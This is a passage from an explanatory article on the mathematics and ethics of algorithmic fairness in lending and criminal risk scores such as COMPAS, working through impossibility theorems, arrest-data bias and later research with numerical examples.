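FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, and the false positive rates must differ with it. Rule 2 in the loan example has a PPV of 6/7 and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the formula gives

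Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 20%

Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 5.7%

The same formula can separate the causes of the gap in Broward County. The first factor is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, mainly because COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. Unequal base rates therefore made some gap unavoidable under predictive parity, but they did not alone determine its size.

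To show what such a gap could do, Chouldechova imagined a court that gives the minimum penalty to people with low scores and the maximum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If a higher score added a year in prison, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Among those who would reoffend, Black defendants would serve 2.4 months more on average than white defendants.

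A court has three ways to deal with the conflict. It can keep predictive parity and equalize either false positive rates or false negative rates, or it can give up predictive parity and equalize both. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping predictive parity, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thought giving up predictive parity might be preferable, at least in some cases, and noted that a court could do so by setting a different cutoff for each group.

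### The proof for scores

Courts and lenders often use the score itself, not just a cutoff. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result that covers this case. It concerns calibration within groups and two conditions that extend equal error rates to scores. In lending, these two conditions require that the average score among people who would repay be the same in both groups, and that the average among people who would default also be the same in both groups.

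The proof uses only averages. Suppose 50 people in a group each have a score of 70%. If the score is calibrated, 35 of them will repay, and the 50 scores also add up to 35. The same holds at every other score, so the sum of all scores in the group equals the number of people who repay. Dividing both by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate p.

Now let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters. Repayers make up a share p of the group, so its average score is also px + (1 − p)y. Therefore

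p = px + (1 − p)y

which can be rearranged as

y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

The two extra conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 60% and 30%, this means that

y = 1.5 × (1 − x) and y = 0.43 × (1 − x)

Both equations can hold only if 1 − x = 0, so x = 1 and y = 0. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, the lender would have to predict perfectly, giving every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0.

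A calibrated but imperfect score must therefore break at least one of the other conditions. In the earlier example of a calibrated loan score with values of 90%, 70% and 10%, repayers average 79% in group A and 62% in group B, while defaulters average 32% in A and 16% in B. People who behave the same way get lower scores on average in the group with the lower base rate, even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

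The exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and no longer force x to be 1. A lender can then always meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score does not help it predict who will repay. Whether a more useful score can also meet the conditions depends on the data.

Chouldechova's formula allows one more exception, because predictive parity concerns only the people marked positive. Suppose a lender approves only people who are certain to repay, and they make up half of the repayers in each group. In both groups, the lender has a PPV of 100%, a TPR of 50% and no false positives. Calibration rules this case out, because the refused applicants in A would repay more often than those in B.

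Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the problem. If all three hold approximately, then either the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. Later work examined how far the conditions can be met together in practice when some error is tolerated. The theorem makes no assumption about how a score is produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend which condition to give up.

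Demographic parity conflicts with these definitions too. The share of a group that a lender approves is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so the difference between their approval rates is

(base rate in A − base rate in B) × (TPR − FPR)

For Rule 1, this difference is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, which matches its approval rates of 56% and 38%. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, so its decisions are no better than a lottery. Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, since a calibrated score has a different average in each group when base rates differ.

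### The estimated cost in public safety

The proofs show that a court must give something up, but not how much. Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to estimate the loss using the Broward County data. They weighed the violent crime that detention prevents against the cost of holding people in jail. If detaining one person costs as much as a fraction c of a violent crime, the best policy is to apply the same threshold to everybody and detain those whose chance of committing a violent crime is at least c.

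In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that when a court must equalize detention rates or false positive rates across groups, the best policy still detains the riskiest people within each group. But it generally needs a separate risk threshold for each group. For example, a court might detain white defendants whose risk is at least 10%, but Black defendants only if their risk is at least 20%. It would then jail some white defendants who are less risky than Black defendants it releases.

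To measure the effect, they used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants and counted only arrests for violent crimes within two years. They used their own model, trained without race as an input, because it predicted these arrests slightly better than COMPAS did. Every policy detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored as medium or high risk. The table compares three constrained policies with the single threshold.

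| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had drawbacks. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who had no arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

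The increases are relative, and violent arrests were uncommon. In ProPublica's data on violent crime, police arrested about 14% of Black defendants and 9% of white ones for a violent offense within two years. The estimates also depend on holding the number of detainees fixed. A county could meet the same requirements without more violent crime by detaining more people, but those people would lose their liberty. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention ways to ease the choice, such as collecting better data, detaining fewer people from every group, or replacing jail with community supervision. They treat all violent crimes as equally harmful, and all detentions as equally harmful. As they acknowledge, jailing a parent who is her children's only caregiver probably does more harm than jailing someone without children.

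Their result does not depend on unequal base rates. Two groups can have the same average risk while one has more people at the top of the range. A single threshold will then detain more of that group and usually produce more false positives in it. Equal base rates would remove the obstacle in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, but a court that used the safest policy could still violate equalized odds.

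Corbett-Davies and colleagues saw a strong legal argument for a single threshold, because American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to thresholds that differ by race. But they showed that a calibrated score and a single threshold can hide deliberate discrimination. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. A dishonest designer uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. Every score is accurate on average, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but warned that carelessness could have a similar effect. Northpointe's evidence of calibration was therefore not enough to show that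 COMPAS was fair.

### Does rearrest measure crime?

All these figures count arrests, although the court wants to know about crimes, a problem Chouldechova raised herself. According to the FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people without a new arrest may have committed a new crime. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the recorded base rates of 51% and 39% misstate the real difference in reoffending, which might be zero.

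In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) tested whether the racial disparities in COMPAS's error rates would disappear if white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants but escaped arrest more often. For simplicity, they assumed that the records for Black defendants were complete and that police arrested no innocent people.

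For the base rates in ProPublica's counts to be equal, about 296 of the 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest would have to have reoffended undetected. Nobody knows what scores those people had, so the last column below gives the full range, from all of them having low scores to all having medium or high ones.

| | Black defendants, as recorded | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, with 296 more reoffenders |
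|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 4.4% to 29.3% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 36.5% to 60.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 59.1% to 93.8% |

Neither error rate for white defendants reaches the level for Black defendants at any point in its range. If the undetected reoffenders had the same mix of scores as the known ones, the false positive rate for white defendants would fall to 16%, widening the gap. Their positive predictive value would rise to 77%, against 63% for Black defendants, so Northpointe's main defense would also fail. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that under most assumptions, the true disparities would be larger than the recorded ones. Equal rates of offending would make a fair score mathematically possible, but COMPAS would probably look worse.

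How far arrests misrepresent crime depends on the offense. The evidence of bias is strongest for drugs. Surveys cited in the same paper suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. This is a serious problem for ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures, which include arrests for minor offenses. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that arrests for violent crime may not be substantially racially biased, which would make the estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues more reliable.

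Even arrests for violent crime are an uneven measure of offending. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but were generally more likely to arrest white offenders for robbery and assault. Much of this difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places with larger shares of Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who have little trust in the police may cooperate less. If the same pattern held in Broward County, arrests for violent crime would understate Black reoffending relative to white reoffending, the opposite of what critics of arrest data usually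 suspect. However, Florida was not among the 16 states, and the data exclude unreported crimes.

The newest challenge to the idea that fairness reduces accuracy comes from Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that a loss of accuracy means little if the outcome used to measure accuracy is biased, and that a fairness requirement may correct part of the bias. They trained models on the COMPAS data and then required equal shares of Black and other defendants to be classified as high-risk. Measured against records of reoffending, which again means rearrest, the adjusted model made 424 errors and the ordinary one 321. Their argument implies that some of the additional errors are errors in the records, not in the predictions. That may be so, but as they note, no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so the records cannot establish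 that the true loss of accuracy is zero or that it is 9%.

If the critics of arrest data are right, the proofs remain valid, but it matters which outcome p refers to. For rearrest, the base rates differ, so no imperfect score can be calibrated and also give the same average scores to people with the same outcome in both groups. For actual offending, the base rates may be closer together, and if they were equal, the theorem would no longer rule out such a score. Building one would require knowing who had offended without being caught. A score trained on arrest records would reflect differences in policing as well as behavior, and an auditor who checked it against the same records would find it well calibrated.

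## Since 2017: how far the conflict can be reduced

The proofs of 2016 and 2017 leave a lender or court with three possible responses, all of which researchers have tried. It can accept small differences between groups, predict more accurately, or decide that fairness does not require meeting every definition on the list.

### Accepting small differences

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the conflict remains when the definitions are loosened slightly, but not how much a larger tolerance would reduce it. To find out, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, used Chouldechova's formula to list the false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values that two groups could have for each pair of base rates, in steps of one percentage point. They then counted the combinations in which each measure differed between the groups by no more than a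 chosen tolerance.

With no tolerance, combinations existed only where the base rates were equal. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, there were many wherever the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. Bell and colleagues report that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common. Base rates near 50% and accurate prediction both made the task easier. At the 5-point tolerance, there were 7,554 combinations with a positive predictive value below 25% and 10,007 with one of 75% or more. Scarcity also helps, because a lender with well-calibrated scores and money for only a few loans will approve only the applicants with the highest scores, which raises its positive predictive value.

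In the loan example, suppose a very cautious lender approves half of the repayers in each group, along with two defaulters in A and one in B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 50% and a positive predictive value of 93.75%, while the false positive rates are 5% in A and 1.4% in B. Each measure differs by less than 5 percentage points between the groups, although the base rates are 30 points apart. But a defaulter in A is still 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as one in B, and half of all repayers are refused. A tolerance in percentage points is easy to meet when the rates are small. For this reason, Than (2026) compares groups by ratios in *No-Free-Fairness*.

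In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, well within the promising range. Suppose a tool had a positive predictive value of 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white ones, and true positive rates of 50% and 55%. Its false positive rates would be 28.5% and 23.8% by Chouldechova's formula, compared with the 44.8% and 23.5% that ProPublica found. None of these three measures would differ by more than 5 points between the groups, but the tool would miss half of the Black defendants who were arrested again, up from 28%.

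Bell and colleagues also looked for nearly fair selections in real data, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and an American census survey. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected trait, they used a computer to look for a selection of people, 30% of them chosen wrongly, in which all three measures nearly matched across groups. The search succeeded for at least some selection sizes in 29 cases. One failure involved an outcome on the German exam that applied to 27% of rural students and 9% of urban ones. The search did succeed in data on travel times, where the gap was slightly larger, with base rates from 49% to 69% across racial groups.

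These experiments are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the computer selected people whose true outcomes it already knew. They show that a nearly fair selection exists, but not that a lender could find it from loan applications. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate problem. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) offers one method, which adjusts a trained model's output to bring it as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time. In their experiments, it improved fairness on the different definitions with little loss of performance. The problem gets harder when an auditor divides people by race and sex together, because the largest gap in base rates between groups usually grows.

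A different approach keeps exact equality but asks for calibration at one stage of the decision and equal error rates at another. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a proposal of this kind by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar. Rule 1 can illustrate it. Suppose the lender gives each applicant one of four scores, equal to the repayment rates that Rule 1 produces:

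| | Score of those Rule 1 approves | Score of those Rule 1 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85.7% | 27.3% |
| Group B | 63.2% | 9.7% |

Each score matches the repayment rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated. If the lender approves everyone above 50%, it makes the same decisions as Rule 1, which satisfy equalized odds. Repayers' average scores still differ between the groups, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies, but those averages don't affect who gets a loan. This works only while the lender keeps the 50% cutoff. If it raised the cutoff to 70% to reduce its losses, it would refuse everyone in group B.

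The survey also describes systems that decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. If the cases the system keeps have equal base rates in both groups, it can satisfy all the definitions on those cases, but the conflict returns once the person's decisions are included. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead weaken calibration. Their weaker condition, Spanning, can hold together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

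### Predicting better

Perfect prediction removes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, so it is natural to ask whether better prediction reduces it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for yes-or-no outcomes. If a score is calibrated for the population as a whole, then

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × gap in group membership

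Miscalibration here is the difference between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin add up these differences over all scores and both outcomes. They give a difference more weight when it concerns many people and when both groups are well represented among them.

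The mean squared error is the average of (outcome − score)², where the outcome is 1 for repayers and 0 for defaulters. The gap in group membership is the share of repayers who belong to A minus the share of defaulters who do. In the loan example, 60 of the 90 repayers and 40 of the 110 defaulters belong to A, so the gap is 0.667 − 0.364 = 0.303, whatever rule the lender uses.

The identity comes from splitting the statistical link between group and repayment into parts. Repayers from A make up 30% of all applicants, but would make up only 22.5% if group and repayment were unrelated. The difference, 0.075, is the covariance. A score that is calibrated overall accounts for part of this covariance, equal to 0.303 times the variance of the score. The rest must appear as miscalibration or imbalance. A more informative score has a higher variance, so less of the covariance remains.

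To apply this to Rule 1, we can treat approval and refusal as two scores. Of the 94 people approved across both groups, 72 repay, so an approval counts as a score of 76.6%. Of the 106 people refused, 18 would have repaid, so a refusal counts as 17.0%. The mean squared error is 0.159, and the total is 0.159 × 0.303 = 0.048. Rule 1 has equal error rates, so there is no imbalance and the whole total is miscalibration.

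For Rule 2, the mean squared error is 0.127, so miscalibration and imbalance total 0.127 × 0.303 = 0.039. Approved applicants repay equally often in both groups, so all the miscalibration is among the refused, who are 58% of applicants. Group A makes up 38% of the refused and group B 62%, and their repayment rates differ by 0.189. Miscalibration is therefore 0.58 × 0.38 × 0.62 × 0.189 = 0.026. The remaining 0.013 is imbalance, which arises because defaulters in A get loans more often than defaulters in B.

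Rule 3 satisfies demographic parity. It treats A as before but approves 56 people in B, of whom 27 repay and 29 default.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among 200 applicants | 40 | 30 | 52 |
| Mean squared error | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.186 |
| Miscalibration | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.075 |
| Imbalance | 0 | 0.013 | −0.019 |
| Total | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.056 |

Total unfairness is smallest for the most accurate rule and largest for the least accurate. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements for this kind of prediction. A correction that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that raises the error increases the total.

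The total can be misleading, however, because a negative part can cancel a positive one. Under Rule 3, repayers and defaulters in B are both more likely to get a loan than their counterparts in A, so the imbalance is negative and cancels part of the miscalibration. The total is 0.056, but the two parts add up to 0.094 if their signs are ignored. Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that an advantage of one kind morally makes up for a disadvantage of another. A smaller total also does not make Rule 2 fairer than Rule 1. Someone who cares most about equal error rates will prefer Rule 1, which has no imbalance.

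Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on the COMPAS data and three other standard datasets. As they gave their COMPAS models more information, the models became more accurate and the total fell as predicted. They also tried correction methods from two widely used software packages. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. As they penalized one model more heavily for imbalance, the imbalance shrank, but miscalibration grew by a larger amount.

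The strict conflict depends on the outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an example to show that it can disappear when the outcome is an amount. Suppose applicants may repay any share of a loan, with every share equally likely. The lender can tell only whether someone will repay more than half, and it predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for the others. If 90% of group A and 10% of group B are in the upper half, and the groups have the same distribution within each half, then A repays 70% on average and B repays 30%. The prediction is still calibrated in both groups, and people who repay the same amount get the same prediction. The example requires the lender to place everyone in the correct half, which no real lender can do, and Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the conflict returns.

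Better prediction helps with yes-or-no outcomes, but Than distinguishes three limits on how much. First, some outcomes are partly a matter of chance. If the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve in one group is 20%, a lender that wants equal error rates must misjudge at least 20% of people in every group. Second, small groups supply little data, so a system may learn their patterns badly even where a perfect rule exists. Third, a model may be too simple to represent one group's pattern, however much data it has. Than's result about limited data concerns the worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee but does not predict how a particular lender will do.

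### Which definitions does fairness require?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) questions whether there is a moral conflict to reduce. He examines eleven statistical criteria, including all the group definitions in the loan example, and uses a thought experiment about coins to argue that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness.

In Hedden's thought experiment, everyone in a population receives a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair because it uses the only relevant fact about each person, ignores which room they are in, and can be expected to do better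 than any other method.

In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
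| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

The algorithm violates all of the eleven criteria except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden reasons that if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness cannot require that criterion. The example also shows that Elzayn and Goldin's total can hide large imbalances. With equal base rates, the total is zero because the imbalance of +0.1675 among people whose coins land heads cancels the imbalance of −0.1675 among the others.

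The rooms' error rates differ because most coins in A are far from the 0.5 cutoff and so are easy to predict, while most in B are close to it. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* had made the general point that error rates depend both on how risk is spread within a group and on how the decision-maker treats its members. Suppose ten more people enter room B with coins labeled 0.9, and nine of the coins land heads and one lands tails. The algorithm predicts heads for all ten, so the room's false positive rate rises from 40% to 45% and its true positive rate from 60% to 79%, even though the predictions for everyone already there stay the same.

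Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cutoff to everyone. Accurate estimates can require using a protected trait such as sex. Women are less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for men and women for this reason. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow exceptions to the single cutoff where a decision has wider effects, for example if different lending standards would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

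Hedden acknowledges that race is not much like the rooms in his example, which have no history of oppression and do not influence how coins land. He replies that a single fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether the criterion matters in the cases people argue about. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) press this objection in *People are not coins*. A court cannot learn about a defendant by releasing them many times, as one can learn about a coin by tossing it repeatedly, so it relies on what similar people did.

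Viganò and colleagues argue that judging people by the behavior of others is wrong unless something justifies it, because it fails to treat them as individuals. For example, an insurer treats a driver as an individual when it sets her price from her own accident record, but not when it uses the accidents of other people her age. Large benefits may justify the practice, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups. Equalized odds could ensure this. Viganò and colleagues argue only that Hedden's coin example cannot rule out this possibility, and do not claim to have shown that it is true.

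Their principle is disputed. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that even individual evidence depends on generalizations, and an insurer that uses a driver's past accidents does assume that people tend to repeat their past behavior. Hedden's paper also has a version of the case without coins, in which people scored by any calibrated tool for predicting reoffending are sent to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the tool is not unfair to anyone because of their room. This tool does rely on other people's records, so Viganò and colleagues could answer that it is not clearly fair to begin with, but any unfairness would have nothing to do with the rooms.

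So a gap in error rates does not by itself prove unfairness. Hedden accepts that it can be evidence of unfairness, for instance that an algorithm relies on stand-ins for race. The strength of that evidence depends on how risk is spread within each group, which a court would have to investigate.

Hedden defends keeping calibration because a score should be equally good evidence about everybody. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes that calibration ensures this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the argument, everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect score can be calibrated for all of them. Suppose 70% of applicants with a score of 70% repay in both A and B, but the figure is 80% for homeowners and 60% for renters. The score then indicates the same chance of repayment for A and B, but not for homeowners and renters.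 Hu also warns that philosophers can be misled when they apply intuitions from very simple cases to real algorithms.

A calibrated score can also hide discrimination, as the example of the dishonest designer showed. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by neighborhood, ignores their income and credit history, and refuses creditworthy Black applicants from high-risk areas. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz argue that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. By that standard, the redlining bank would be unfair, but the coin algorithm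 would not, because nobody can improve it.

### Whether to trust the data

All these arguments assume that the outcome is known. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the disagreement to what people assume about measurement. A college may want to admit applicants with perseverance, but it can see only their answers to a survey about it. The paper places perseverance in the "construct space" and the survey answers in the "observed space". The college bases its decisions on the answers, even though the fairness of those decisions depends on the applicants' actual perseverance.

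Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that could bridge the gap between people's real qualities and the data about them. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect those qualities closely, so people who look alike on paper are alike. Under "we're all equal", the groups have similar real qualities, so a large difference between them in the data comes from the way society produced or recorded it. Friedler and colleagues argue that a decision-maker can guarantee similar treatment of similar people only under the first assumption, and that methods for equal treatment of groups need the second. They find that nearly all proposed methods implicitly rely on one or the other.

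*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies this to arrest records. A court usually cannot measure actual reoffending, so it has to assume, for instance, that arrests reflect it accurately or that the groups reoffend at the same rate.

The lender's decision depends on whether the base rates of 60% and 30% are accurate. If they are, approving both groups equally often means making worse loans in B. If the groups are really alike, the records understate B's rate, and so will a score calibrated to them. There may also be a real difference that the records exaggerate, and no proof can establish by how much. Assuming the records are accurate does not settle who is responsible for the difference, because accurate records can still reflect earlier discrimination, as in Kusner and colleagues' case of the prejudiced employers. Friedler and colleagues touch on this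 when they ask at what point in a person's life a college should measure ability. The later it measures, the more the effects of any earlier injustice will be treated as facts about the applicant.

Institutions can adopt a definition of fairness because it is convenient, without having thought about the choice. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, note that many legal and professional frameworks use demographic parity because it requires no data on true outcomes. Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, so they recommend that regulators examine base rates before enforcing it.

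### Why no checklist is complete

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of tests can certify that a system is fair, so an auditor can't avoid choosing among definitions by testing for as many as possible. The name refers to the Pokémon slogan about catching every creature.

Many fairness criteria compare the two groups' averages of some quantity. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 for each person the lender approves and 0 for everyone else. Two groups can have the same average and still differ. If everyone in group A earns $40,000, while half of group B earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000, the average incomes are equal, but half of B and nobody in A earns more than $50,000. An auditor could add a test for that share, but other pairs of groups would pass both tests and fail a third. Smola and Smola prove that unless the groups' data have exactly the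 same distribution, a system that passes every test on a finite list will fail some other test, even if the base rates are equal. They also show how to construct that test.

Longer lists still help because, under standard assumptions about the data, each well-chosen test shrinks the largest difference that could remain. An infinite list can even be complete in a limited sense. For example, if approval rates are equal at every possible cutoff, scores have the same distribution in both groups. But complete lists bring back the old conflict, because when base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one can pass the complete lists for any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration.

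Smola and Smola also considered removing all trace of group membership from the data before anyone builds a model. When base rates differ, data that completely hide group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, are useless for predicting that outcome. Group membership can still be partly hidden, and they calculate the best compromise between fairness and predictive power. The further apart the base rates are, the more fairness the designer must give up to keep the same predictive power.

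Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as a possible unfairness, but many differences are harmless. The people in Hedden's two rooms have different coins, but nobody has wronged them. A failed test therefore shows only that the groups differ in some respect. Someone still has to judge whether that difference matters for a loan or a jail term, and how large a difference is acceptable.

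That judgment includes deciding how to use a prediction. The survey in *Communications of the ACM* cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not what they may do. It also cites Sandra Mayson, who would treat a high risk score as a reason to offer support.

The lender faces a smaller version of the same problem. Rules 1 and 2 differ only in ten loans to people in B who would default. No theorem settles whether giving would-be defaulters in B the same chance of a loan as those in A is worth the cost of those ten loans.

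## Since 2018: fairness corrections that harm their intended beneficiaries

The ten extra loans that separate Rule 1 from Rule 2 cost the lender money, but they can also harm the people who get them, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a lower credit score and will find the next loan harder to get. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that, when such later effects are counted, a lender that follows a fairness definition can leave a disadvantaged group worse off than a lender that seeks only profit.

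### Loans that lower credit scores

In their model, a borrower's credit score rises by a fixed amount after a repayment and falls by a fixed amount after a default. A refusal leaves it unchanged. For their simulation, Liu and colleagues assumed a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can then expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The table applies the same numbers to group B in the loan example and averages the change over all 100 applicants. Rule 3 is the earlier demographic parity example, in which the lender approves 56 people in each group.

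| Lender's rule | Approved in B, repay | Approved in B, default | Average change in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 (predictive parity, equal opportunity) | 24 | 4 | +12 |
| Rule 1 (equalized odds) | 24 | 14 | −3 |
| Equal approvals, best case | 30 | 26 | −16.5 |
| Rule 3 (equal approvals) | 27 | 29 | −23.25 |

Only 30 people in group B would repay, so a lender that approves 56 must approve at least 26 who will default. Even in that best case, B's average score falls by 16.5 points. Group A's average rises by 24 points under every rule in the table, so equal approvals widen the gap between the groups' average scores by at least 40.5 points, compared with 12 under Rule 2.

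Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that the lender approves. The curve rises while the lender is adding people who will probably repay, then turns down. The group improves where the curve is above zero, stagnates where it is at zero, and declines where it is below zero. The earlier example of a calibrated score can illustrate this shape. In that example, group B has 10 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 70% chance and 70 with a 10% chance, and the lender approves the safest first.

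| Approved in B | Average change in B's score | Region |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.25 | Improvement |
| 30 | +6.75 | Greatest improvement |
| 33 | +2.9 | Improvement, but less than with 10 loans |
| 40 | −6 | Decline |

If a default costs the lender four times what a repayment earns, the lender will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, which means 40 people in A and 10 in B. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-seeking lender never causes a decline if, as here, it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. They call a decline "active harm" and use "relative harm" for an improvement smaller than the profit-seeking lender would have brought, as with 33 loans here.

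Requiring a lender to approve both groups at the same rate puts a small minority most at risk, because the most profitable common rate depends on the groups' relative sizes. When B makes up a quarter of all applicants, that rate is 30%. B then reaches the top of its curve, while the lender turns away some safe applicants in A. When B makes up only a tenth, the lender earns more by approving 40% of each group, which keeps all its safe customers in A but brings losses in B, and B declines.

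Equal opportunity is often safer because the lender doesn't have to make up for a shortage of repayers by approving people who will default. But it can also hurt the disadvantaged group. If a profit-seeking lender already approves a larger share of repayers in that group than in the other group, it can meet the definition by lending to fewer people in the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues found settings where demographic parity harms a group and equal opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse is true.

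They then simulated lending with the same 301,536 credit scores from 2003 that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed it about as much as maximizing profit did. When a default cost ten times as much, neither definition caused a decline.

These results show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens, because the 75 and 150 points are assumptions and the model covers a single round of loans. The average also hides individual gains. With 56 approvals in B, in the best case six repayers whom Rule 2 leaves out get loans, and each gains 75 points. If the lender underestimates B's ability to repay, it already lends too little, so a fairness requirement is more likely to help.

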